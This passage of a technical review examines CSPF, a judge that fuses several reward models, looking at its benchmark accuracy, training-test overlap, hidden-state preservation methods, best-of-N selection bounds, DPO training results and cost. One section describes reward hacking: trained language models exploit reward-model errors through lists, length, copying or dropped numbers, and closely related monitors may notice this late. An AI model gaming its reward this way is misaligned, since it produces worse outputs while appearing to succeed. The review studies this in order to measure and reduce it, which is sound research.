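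If this reconstruction is right, PPE off6 shrinks the differences between judges. Two judges that score 70 and 68 per cent on non-tie pairs would score 61.8 and 60.6 per cent with ties included. Non-tie accuracy is also better for comparison with LM-Arena accuracy, because each pair in CSPF's training data has a preferred response.

### How much of the training carries over

CSPF scores 7.6 points higher than the released Skywork model on LM-Arena, but only 1.6 points higher on PPE's non-tie pairs. Much of what CSPF learned from the LM-Arena votes may therefore be specific to those votes, for example because it depends on the style of particular models or the mix of prompts.

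Skywork also had less room to improve on PPE. It started 7 points higher there, and CSPF ended at a similar level on both datasets. If disagreement among voters limits any judge to about 70 per cent, CSPF came close to that limit on both.

Fine-tuning Skywork itself with LoRA raised its accuracy on LM-Arena by 5.8 points but lowered its PPE off6 by 0.5 and its PPE non-tie accuracy by 0.6. Training the adapter on the same votes, with Skywork frozen, raised the two PPE measures by 0.9 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the LoRA result as a trade-off between accuracy on the target domain and accuracy elsewhere.

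LoRA lowered accuracy mostly on easy prompts, where it fell from 61.29 to 59.11 per cent. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on maths and 0.2 on hard prompts, and fell by less than a point in each of the other three groups. LoRA can change how Skywork processes every response, so it can overwrite features that were useful on PPE. The adapter can learn to ignore such features, but it cannot remove them from Skywork's hidden states.

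The comparison includes only one LoRA run, and a smaller learning rate or earlier stopping might have kept most of the gain on LM-Arena without the loss on PPE. Still, the 1.8-point difference between LoRA and the adapter on non-tie pairs is much larger than the difference between the adapter and CSPF.

### Half a point from two more experts

CSPF scores 0.50 points higher than the adapter on PPE off6 and 0.39 points higher on non-tie pairs. This is the closest comparison in the main results between one expert and three.

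One source of uncertainty is the choice of test pairs. When two judges evaluate the same pairs, only the pairs on which their verdicts differ affect the gap. If they differ on a share $d$ of $n$ pairs, and the gap is small, its standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With a tie share of 41 per cent, PPE has about 9,500 non-tie pairs. The standard error of the 0.39-point gap between CSPF and the adapter would be 0.23 points if they differed on 5 per cent of those pairs, 0.32 if they differed on 10 per cent, and 0.46 if they differed on 20 per cent. The gap is less than two standard errors in all three cases. CSPF's lead of 1.6 points over the released Skywork model is much more reliable, since it would exceed three standard errors even if those two judges differed on 20 per cent of the pairs.

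Random seeds are a separate source of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for the adapter. If its six runs varied as little as CSPF's three, the standard error from seeds would be about 0.13 points, and seed variation alone would be unlikely to explain a gap of 0.50 points. But more runs would not reduce the error from the choice of test pairs, because every run uses the same pairs.

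CSPF also trained for three epochs and the adapter for one. The two extra passes through the LM-Arena votes could have raised CSPF's PPE score by teaching it general preferences, or lowered it by teaching it the peculiarities of those votes. Three experts also beat one in the pool-size experiment, which does not have this problem. There is therefore some evidence beyond the adapter comparison that extra experts help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

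### Overlap and the choice of settings

PPE would overstate CSPF's accuracy if some PPE pairs were also in CSPF's training data. Frick and colleagues call such leakage a very real possibility for their benchmark and suggest collecting new votes from the site to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues describe their LM-Arena dataset as cleaned, but they don't mention checking it for prompts or votes that also appear in PPE.

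If 5 per cent of PPE's non-tie pairs were in the training data and CSPF had memorised the votes on them, its accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, which is nearly its whole lead over Skywork. LoRA trained on the same votes and still lost accuracy on PPE, which is some evidence against a large overlap, although it trained on each vote only once and CSPF did so three times. Naming the source release could settle whether the two sets overlap, because the training votes cannot include PPE's if they date from 2025.

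For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with the first prompt in any benchmark conversation. They later searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the prompts and both responses. These searches find copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. They also cover only Skywork's training data, so they cannot rule out an overlap between PPE and the LM-Arena votes.

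Choosing settings by their PPE results would also exaggerate accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report PPE accuracy for 21 combinations of layer and tokens, for seven expert pools, and for the versions in the component ablation. The pool of Skywork, OffsetBias and ArmoRM also did best on LM-Arena, so the choice of pool is not a concern.

It is less clear whether the PPE results influenced the choice of layer and tokens. The main configuration ranks eighth of the 21 combinations on LM-Arena and fourth on PPE off6. The five best combinations on LM-Arena average 59.95 per cent on PPE off6, about 1.5 points below the main configuration. Zhang and colleagues may have fixed the main configuration before they ran this comparison, but the paper doesn't describe the order of the experiments. Testing on a third dataset that wasn't used for any of these choices would remove the doubt.

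The main configuration also scored slightly lower in the comparison of layers (61.41 per cent) than in the main results, perhaps because the lower figure comes from a single run. Using that figure would reduce CSPF's lead over the adapter from 0.50 points to 0.24.

### Published scores on the same benchmark

Other researchers' PPE results can be compared with CSPF's accuracy only if they measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues report scores for OffsetBias, ArmoRM and GPT-4o that match those of Frick and colleagues, so both teams seem to use accuracy on non-tie pairs. The table lists these scores alongside the non-tie figures from Zhang and colleagues, in per cent.

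| Judge | Zhang and colleagues | Frick and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 59.17 | 59.12 | 59.2 |
| ArmoRM | 59.11 | 60.57 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 67.59 | – | 70.6 |
| CSPF | 69.17 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 67.71 | 67.7 |
| Several language-model judges combined | – | 68.59 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | – | – | 77.3 |

The figures for OffsetBias agree almost exactly, but Zhang and colleagues' figures are 1.5 points lower for ArmoRM and 3.0 points lower for Skywork. Sampling error cannot explain these differences if the teams used the same pairs. The teams may have formatted the conversations differently or cut long ones at different points, which can affect some models more than others.

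The 3-point difference matters because Skywork's published score of 70.6 per cent is higher than CSPF's 69.17. This comparison doesn't show that Skywork alone is better, because CSPF uses Skywork's scores and hidden states, and its accuracy might also rise if Skywork processed the conversations as it did in Liu and colleagues' evaluation. But CSPF's gain over Skywork might shrink if part of that gain comes from compensating for a problem with Skywork's inputs. Zhang and colleagues could test this by reproducing the published score and then retraining CSPF.

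The choice of base model seems to matter more than fusion. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same data, and both have the same number of parameters. The Llama version scores 6.7 points higher on PPE, about four times CSPF's lead over Skywork. Using it in CSPF in place of the Qwen3 version would test whether OffsetBias and ArmoRM still add anything to a much stronger expert.

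In Frick and colleagues' experiments, combining judges also brought a small gain: a combination of language-model judges, not trained on votes, scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-4o, the best single judge. CSPF scores 0.6 points higher than this combination, but that difference is too small to rank the two, given the 3-point disagreement over Skywork. Newer language models may also do better than these judges from 2024.

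### Preserving what a model already knows

Researchers have also looked for ways to train a reward model on one dataset without losing accuracy on others. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) aims to protect useful features in the language model at the start of training. The reward head usually starts with random weights, so the first gradient updates that pass through it can distort those features.

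Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original text-generation head next to the new reward head. Both heads read the same hidden states, and training minimises a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The reward term is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the most stable version, the text term trains the model to give the preferred response a high probability, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing text.

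The team trained models on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, starting from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on two others: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Method | Unified-Feedback (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
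|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model with trained head | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three reward models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM beat ordinary training by 1.1 points on the familiar dataset and by 6.4 and 2.2 points on the two unfamiliar ones. Combining three reward models also helped more on unfamiliar data, with gains of 0.7 points on the familiar dataset and 3.4 and 2.5 on the others. A test on familiar data alone would have understated the benefit of both methods.

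The frozen model did worst on all three datasets, although CSPF succeeded with frozen experts. Yang and colleagues, however, froze a small general-purpose language model that had not yet learned to score responses, whereas CSPF's experts already had extensive preference training. Increasing the number of pairs from 40,000 to 400,000 did not improve Yang and colleagues' frozen model on its own dataset, where its score went from 63.9 to 63.8 per cent. The hidden states or the small head probably limited its performance, rather than the number of labels.

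Distortion by a random head also cannot explain why LoRA lowered Skywork's accuracy on PPE, because Zhang and colleagues kept Skywork's existing reward head. More likely, Skywork overfit to the LM-Arena votes.

A newer method, ANCHOR, limits how far the hidden states can move. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* on weak-to-strong learning, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's preferences. The small model stands in for human supervisors who can't fully evaluate a more capable system.

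ANCHOR runs each response through the model in training and through a frozen copy of the original. If $H_t$ and $H_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the two hidden states for token $t$, each with $d$ numbers, the penalty for a response of $n$ tokens is

$$D = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left\lVert H_t - H_t^{\text{ref}}\right\rVert^2.$$

Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a small weight, to the usual preference loss. The main version applies the penalty to the last layer. The frozen copy is needed only during training, so the penalty doesn't slow the finished reward model.

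Le and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and tested it on others that measure the same broad quality. For helpfulness, they used HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback. These datasets can differ in their prompts, response styles, annotators and annotation rules, so moving between them is a broader change than moving from LM-Arena to PPE. The next table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, in percentage points above its 1-billion-parameter teacher on each dataset.

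| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Blending trained and original weights | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Smaller LoRA matrices | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method that limited changes to the model outperformed ordinary training on both new datasets. Several of these methods would be easy to try on the Skywork LoRA model, and early stopping requires only saving the model more often.

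The weakest of the three penalties the team tested gave the best results on all three datasets, so an even weaker one might do better. An extremely strong penalty would have almost the same effect as freezing the hidden states. Complete freezing is therefore probably too restrictive for a model that still has to learn to judge responses, even if it works for Skywork.

ANCHOR did not help everywhere. With ANCHOR, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, also trained on HelpSteer3, scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data, while ordinary training almost matched the teacher. Changing the penalty strength or the layer did not fix this. Across all combinations of models and datasets, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

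Le and colleagues also compared their models with large models trained on the datasets' original labels. Their averages imply that a model scores about 5.2 points lower on a dataset when it is trained on another dataset's original labels instead of that dataset's own. Better hidden states may recover some of this loss, but not the part that comes from annotators following different rules. The experiments don't show how large that part is.

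### Tests with other judges and languages

The 5.2-point loss is about ten times the difference between CSPF and the adapter on PPE off6. A modest change in annotators or instructions could therefore outweigh the benefit of two extra experts, or increase it. PPE cannot show which, because its voters come from the same site as the training votes.

Which experts are useful can also depend on how "better" is defined. In Frick and colleagues' tables, OffsetBias ranks third of 16 judges on PPE's separate correctness set but 26th of 29 on human votes. A fused judge that learned from votes to rely less on OffsetBias might become worse at detecting errors. Zhang and colleagues tested CSPF only on the human votes.

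Creative writing may be an even harder test, since widely used reward models did barely better than chance on Ying and colleagues' writing pairs. CSPF might do better if its experts' hidden states contain information about style that their scores leave out. It might also do no better than chance if it mostly learned what LM-Arena visitors like.

PPE could provide a first test of whether CSPF's lead holds across languages. It contains 7,196 non-English prompts, enough to compare CSPF with Skywork and the adapter separately on English, Chinese and Russian. Votes from compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing AI models, would add a different population of voters. If CSPF kept its lead on PPE's French prompts but lost it on compar:IA's French prompts, language alone would be unlikely to explain the loss, and the next step would be to examine the voters or the models they compared.

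## Using a combined judge to select or train responses

PPE gives every judge the same pairs to compare. In practice, developers use a reward model to choose among many responses to a prompt (best-of-N selection) or to train a language model, so its scores influence which responses people see. Zhang and colleagues have not tested CSPF in either use and list both among the open questions.

### Why a search finds a judge's errors

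In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a judge ranks eulogies perfectly, except that it greatly overrates the 2 per cent that end with a pun. About 4 per cent of random pairs include such a eulogy, so the fault lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 4 points. But a set of 64 eulogies has a 73 per cent chance of including at least one, and the judge will usually pick it, so a fault that barely affects pairwise accuracy can decide most best-of-64 selections.

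Ordinary noise has a milder effect. Suppose the quality of responses and the judge's errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge picks the higher-scoring of two responses, that response will on average have a score of 0.80 and a true quality of 0.40. If it picks the highest-scoring of 16, the averages are 2.50 and 1.25, while a perfect judge would pick a response with an average quality of 1.77. Choosing from 16 responses still gives a better result than choosing from two, but the score overstates the chosen response's quality by more.

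Training on the reward can take a model much further from its original behaviour than selecting among its responses can. If puns earn high scores, reinforcement learning may spread them from one eulogy in 50 to nearly all of them. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting a judge's errors instead of writing better responses.

Researchers measure how far a model has moved by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its new and original distributions of responses. For best-of-N selection, this divergence is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.2 for 64 responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found much higher divergences with reinforcement learning.

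### Ensembles with different pretraining

An average of several reward models should be harder to exploit if the models make different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it matters when in training the models begin to differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch on general text, each with a different random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, again with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. Some of their ensembles combined five models with different pretraining, and others combined five that differed only in fine-tuning.

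The 25 models had similar pairwise accuracy on familiar data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. However, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 responses was best.

The team used the largest reward models to choose the best of up to 64 summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

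| Judge | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3 |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning | 87.3 |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0 |

The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and it may share some of the judges' errors, so the team repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. Ensembles again beat single models, and ensembles of differently pretrained models again gave the best summaries. In a second task, helpful dialogue, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly when choosing the best of 32 responses.

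During reinforcement learning, the larger evaluator's scores sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. PaLM 2's ratings showed more of this decline than the larger evaluator, which was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. A developer who monitors training with a closely related reward model may therefore notice reward hacking too late.

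No ensemble prevented reward hacking altogether. Training for helpfulness raised the share of responses written as lists to about 50 per cent, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. In each case, the individual reward models favoured the same behaviour, so averaging their scores could not correct it.

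The language model was moving away from the preference data, so the reward models also had to score unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction on such responses and still agree with each other.

CSPF's experts come from two pretrained families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, which gives the pool some diversity. But the trained fusion module can make errors that none of the experts makes, as it did when it used hidden states from early layers. We therefore can't infer from results for averaged ensembles how easily a language model could exploit CSPF.

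### How errors grow with the number of candidates

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab worked out how much a search can exploit the errors that remain after averaging. Let $q_k$ be the quality of candidate $k$, $b$ an offset common to all responses to the prompt, and $z_k$ the remaining error of the averaged score:

$$R_k = q_k + b + z_k.$$

The main assumption is that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors become rare at least as quickly as in a normal distribution. For every number $\lambda$ and some constant $v$, the errors must satisfy

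$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}.$$

If the errors are normal, $v$ is their variance. The candidates' errors may depend on one another.

The proof bounds the largest error among $K$ candidates. An exponential turns the maximum into a sum that is easier to bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k z_k\Big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

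This holds for any positive $\lambda$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$. The expected amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality is therefore at most

$$b + \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The search can also miss a better candidate. If the judge chose candidate $c$ although $a$ was the best, then $q_c + z_c \ge q_a + z_a$, so the loss in quality is at most $z_c - z_a$. Since $z_a$ may be very negative, this gives a bound twice as large:

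$$\mathbb{E}[q_a - q_c] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The offset $b$ cancels because it is the same for all the candidates.

The bound on the loss grows slowly with the number of candidates $K$, because it is proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 16 to 256 candidates raises it by 41 per cent. Averaging judges lowers $v$, but correlated errors limit the benefit. If the errors are normal and equally large, an average of judges with an effective number $J_{\text{eff}}$ has the same bound with $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates as a single judge has with $K$. Three independent judges can therefore select from 4,096 candidates with the same bound as a single judge selecting from 16. If the three judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 1.36 and the same bound allows only 44 candidates.

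The constant $v$ can be much larger than the variance if large errors are rare. For the judge that overrates puns in one eulogy out of 50, $v$ must be about six times the variance of the error. A developer who estimated the variance from typical responses and used it as $v$ would get too low a bound.

The theorem also covers searches that use earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the same assumption about errors holds after each step. Training can violate this assumption because the model learns to write the kinds of responses the judge overrates. The bound is therefore more relevant to best-of-N selection than to a long training run.

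Afrin and Shihab first checked the formulas in simulations with normal errors. They tried 120 combinations of pool size, error correlation and number of candidates, with 50,000 simulated prompts for each. The mean overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its bound, and the mean loss in quality never exceeded 12 per cent of its bound. The bound on the loss is therefore far above the mean loss even when its assumptions hold.

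They then used real reward models to choose among responses from two small language models. The table compares one judge with a pool of four when each selected from 32 candidates:

| Language model | Measure | One judge | Four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | overstatement | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| SmolLM2 | loss in quality | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 0.5B | overstatement | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 0.5B | loss in quality | 1.72 | 1.45 |

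Combining judges reduced the overstatement of the winning score by 33 and 46 per cent, but it reduced the loss in quality of the chosen response by only 10 and 16 per cent. The study measured quality with another reward model and tested only one pool of each kind, so the figures could differ for other judges.

On maths problems with known answers, five judges together chose slightly more correct attempts than a single judge did on average, and overstatement again fell. None of the more elaborate rules for combining the five scores chose significantly more correct answers than the plain mean. The researchers also derived a guarantee from measurements on 80 pairs of attempts. It was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

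The argument depends only on the error of the final score, so it could apply to CSPF as well as to an average. CSPF's accuracy on PPE doesn't determine $v$, so to use the argument, researchers would have to measure CSPF's errors on responses from the language model they want to improve.

### From pairwise accuracy to a trained model

Frick and colleagues, who created PPE, tested directly whether a reward model's accuracy on given pairs predicts the results of training with it. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two benchmarks of knowledge and maths questions, and had the original model write 16 responses to each prompt.

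Each reward model then scored all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, the team paired the reward model's highest-scoring response with another at a randomly drawn rank, using the same ranks for all nine reward models. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, so the reward model doesn't score new responses during training. Its errors can still affect the result, because each chosen response is the one it scored highest out of 16.

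Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models with each other and with three untrained Llama models, without knowing which was which. The team collected 12,190 votes and fitted Bradley-Terry scores on the usual Arena scale, where the original model scored 1178. The table gives the scores of the nine trained models, each with a 95 per cent interval of about ±10 points.

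| Reward model used for training | Arena score | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70 billion parameters | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene, 8 billion | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 1204 | +26 |
| OffsetBias | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | +11 |
| Older Skywork, based on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1176 | −2 |
| Older Skywork, based on Gemma 2, 27 billion | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 1173 | −5 |
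| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 1172 | −6 |

The best reward model raised the score by 38 points, equivalent to winning about 55 per cent of comparisons with the original model. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no improvement.

Accuracy on human votes predicted these results better than any other measure in PPE. Measures of how well a reward model ranks the language models that wrote the responses had almost no correlation with the outcome. A judge can rank the models correctly while making many mistakes on individual pairs, and DPO learns from the individual pairs. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the outcome. But the team had picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, and the correlation can be different in a broader group.

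The prediction improved when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the categories of prompt where each reward model was weaker. They rescaled the scores in each category to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the nine reward models, then replaced each model's average with a low quantile of its category scores. The correlation with the Arena score peaked at 0.80. They propose that a language model can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one category during training, so strength in other categories doesn't make up for it.

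This estimate is rough because it is based on only nine reward models. If they were a random sample, a 95 per cent interval around 0.80 would run from about 0.3 to 0.96. The researchers also report an overall correlation of 0.77, but nine models are too few to tell whether the small difference from 0.80 is real. They used one base model and one training method, and they warn that reinforcement learning with fresh responses may require different properties in a reward model.

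### What this suggests for CSPF

Zhang and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason to use pairwise accuracy as their main measure. By that measure, CSPF's higher mean on PPE than the adapter that uses only Skywork is encouraging. But on maths, where both judges score lowest, CSPF scores 59.07 per cent and the adapter 59.35.

The gap of 0.28 points is too small to show that CSPF is worse. If the two judges' verdicts differed on just 5 per cent of the 2,564 maths pairs, the standard error of the gap would be 0.44 points. The raw minimum also differs from the measure in the PPE experiment, because maths is harder than the other categories for most of these judges.

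Rescaling the six categories across the ten judges in CSPF's main comparison reverses the order. CSPF's weakest category is still maths, at 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the adapter's is now instruction following, at 0.94. This difference is also small, and it depends on which judges are included. PPE's results therefore don't show which of the two would train a better model.

OffsetBias is another reason to be careful, because it had low accuracy on PPE's human votes, yet training with it clearly improved the original Llama model. Its better results on PPE's correctness set may be more relevant here, because both responses in each pair come from the same language model. LM-Arena voters compare responses from two different models, so a judge can gain accuracy there by recognising the style of the stronger one. That helps little in best-of-N selection, where one model writes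 all the candidates.

A judge's performance at comparing responses can differ greatly from its performance at selecting them, as a result from October 2026 shows. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* also used its linear heads, which judge text about images, to select from 16 captions or answers. Two of the heads had learned to prefer real captions to altered copies. A third had learned to distinguish the captioning model's successes from its failures, as labelled by automatic checks.

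The third head was the least accurate on VL-RewardBench, where a judge compares pairs of responses it is given, with 61.5 per cent against 66.9 and 68.2 for the other two. But it was the only one to select captions with a lower hallucination rate than the model's default output, a drop of 5.1 points. A hallucination here is a mention of an object that isn't in the image. The researchers used the same check to label the training pairs and to measure the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

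Of the two heads trained on altered captions, too, the one with the lower benchmark score selected correct answers more often, by 3.6 points on a set of hard questions about images. Neither did significantly better than an untrained method based on the probability a model assigns to each answer. Each was a single linear head, so the study doesn't test whether combining several frozen models would help.

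The nearest equivalent for CSPF would be to collect human votes on several responses from the language model that developers want to improve, then retrain the fusion module on those votes. Developers could repeat this as the language model changes, but each round would need new votes.

Researchers could test selection without training a language model. CSPF, the Skywork adapter and the released Skywork model could each pick one of the same 64 responses to a prompt, and people could compare the picks without knowing which judge made them. People would need to vote only on prompts where the judges picked different responses. For each pair of judges, about 2,200 votes would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 53 per cent, if the votes were independent. Repeating the test with 4 and 16 responses would show whether one judge's picks win less often as the number of responses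 increases.

### The cost of running three experts

Every new response has to pass through all three of CSPF's experts. Together they have about 24 billion parameters, which take up 48 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes each, compared with 16 gigabytes for Skywork alone. Running them on separate processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. To repeat the PPE experiment with CSPF, a developer would have to run each of the 128,000 responses through all three experts, for a total of 384,000 passes.

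CSPF's fusion module reads hidden states at three-quarters of each expert's depth, so only the final scores require the remaining layers. A version without the scores could stop each expert there and cut the computation in its layers by about a quarter, but it would lose 0.30 points on PPE off6, more than half of CSPF's lead over the adapter.

A developer could also use the adapter, which needs only one expert, and judge three times as many candidates. If scores and quality are jointly normal with correlation $c$, the expected quality of the selected response is $c\,m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values. Going from 16 to 48 candidates raises $m_N$ from 1.77 to 2.23, or by 26 per cent. Under the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy is

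$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi},$$

so CSPF's lead of 69.17 to 68.78 per cent on non-tie pairs implies a correlation only about 2 per cent higher. The adapter with 48 candidates would therefore do considerably better than CSPF with 16. This comparison leaves out the cost of writing the extra responses, which can be higher than the cost of judging them. Rare large errors would also make the larger search less useful than the normal model predicts.

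Another option is to turn several judges into one after training. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, start from a single language model and make eight copies of the feed-forward part of its layers, which transforms each token's hidden state separately. One copy is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training the whole network on preferences, they average the copies' weights to get back a model of the original size:

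$$\Theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e = 0.25.$$

Here $\Theta_0$ stands for the weights of the copy that is always active. A short extra round of training on 1,000 preference pairs sets the proportions $g_e$ for the other copies.

Fu and Xue measured the cost with TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters:

| Judge | Training time (hours) | Time per batch of 32 (milliseconds) |
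|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 1.0 | 382 |
| Four separate reward models | 4.0 | 1,544 |
| Eight copies before merging | 1.5 | 914 |
| Merged model | 2.0 | 382 |

The merged model was as fast as an ordinary reward model and four times as fast as the ensemble. It also predicted human preferences better. On a test of helpfulness, the best merged version scored 57.6 per cent, against 55.0 for the mean of four reward models and 44.6 for the ordinary one. All three scores are low, since guessing between two responses would score about 50 per cent.

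The researchers then trained language models on the different rewards, and GPT-4.1 nano compared their responses. The model trained with the best merged judge won 22.0 per cent of comparisons with the one trained on the ensemble mean, lost 17.6 per cent and tied the rest. A model trained with another merged judge, which was trained with four active copies per token instead of six, lost to the ensemble-mean model more often than it won. Reward hacking also remained. When a model was trained with a merged judge, a larger reward model's scores for its responses rose and then fell, though they ended well above those for a model trained with the ordinary judge. The experiments covered only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

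Developers cannot merge all of CSPF's experts by averaging their weights. Averaging works in UMM-RM because all the copies start with the same weights and keep the same structure. Skywork and the two Llama-based experts have different architectures, so their weights don't correspond. Averaging OffsetBias and ArmoRM is possible, since they share a base model. But a common starting point made ensembles less effective in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, so the pools that are easiest to merge may also share the most errors.

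Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights. CSPF would score a large set of responses, and a single model would learn to reproduce the differences between CSPF's scores. That model could be initialized from Skywork or a stronger reward model. The experts would have to run only while preparing the training data, and the responses would need no new human votes.

The distilled model would also learn CSPF's errors and might make new ones on unfamiliar responses. Since CSPF is only half a point more accurate than the adapter on PPE off6, even a small loss of accuracy in distillation would cancel the benefit of the two extra experts. A fair test would compare the distilled model with the adapter, which already runs on one expert, both on given pairs and in choosing the best of many responses.
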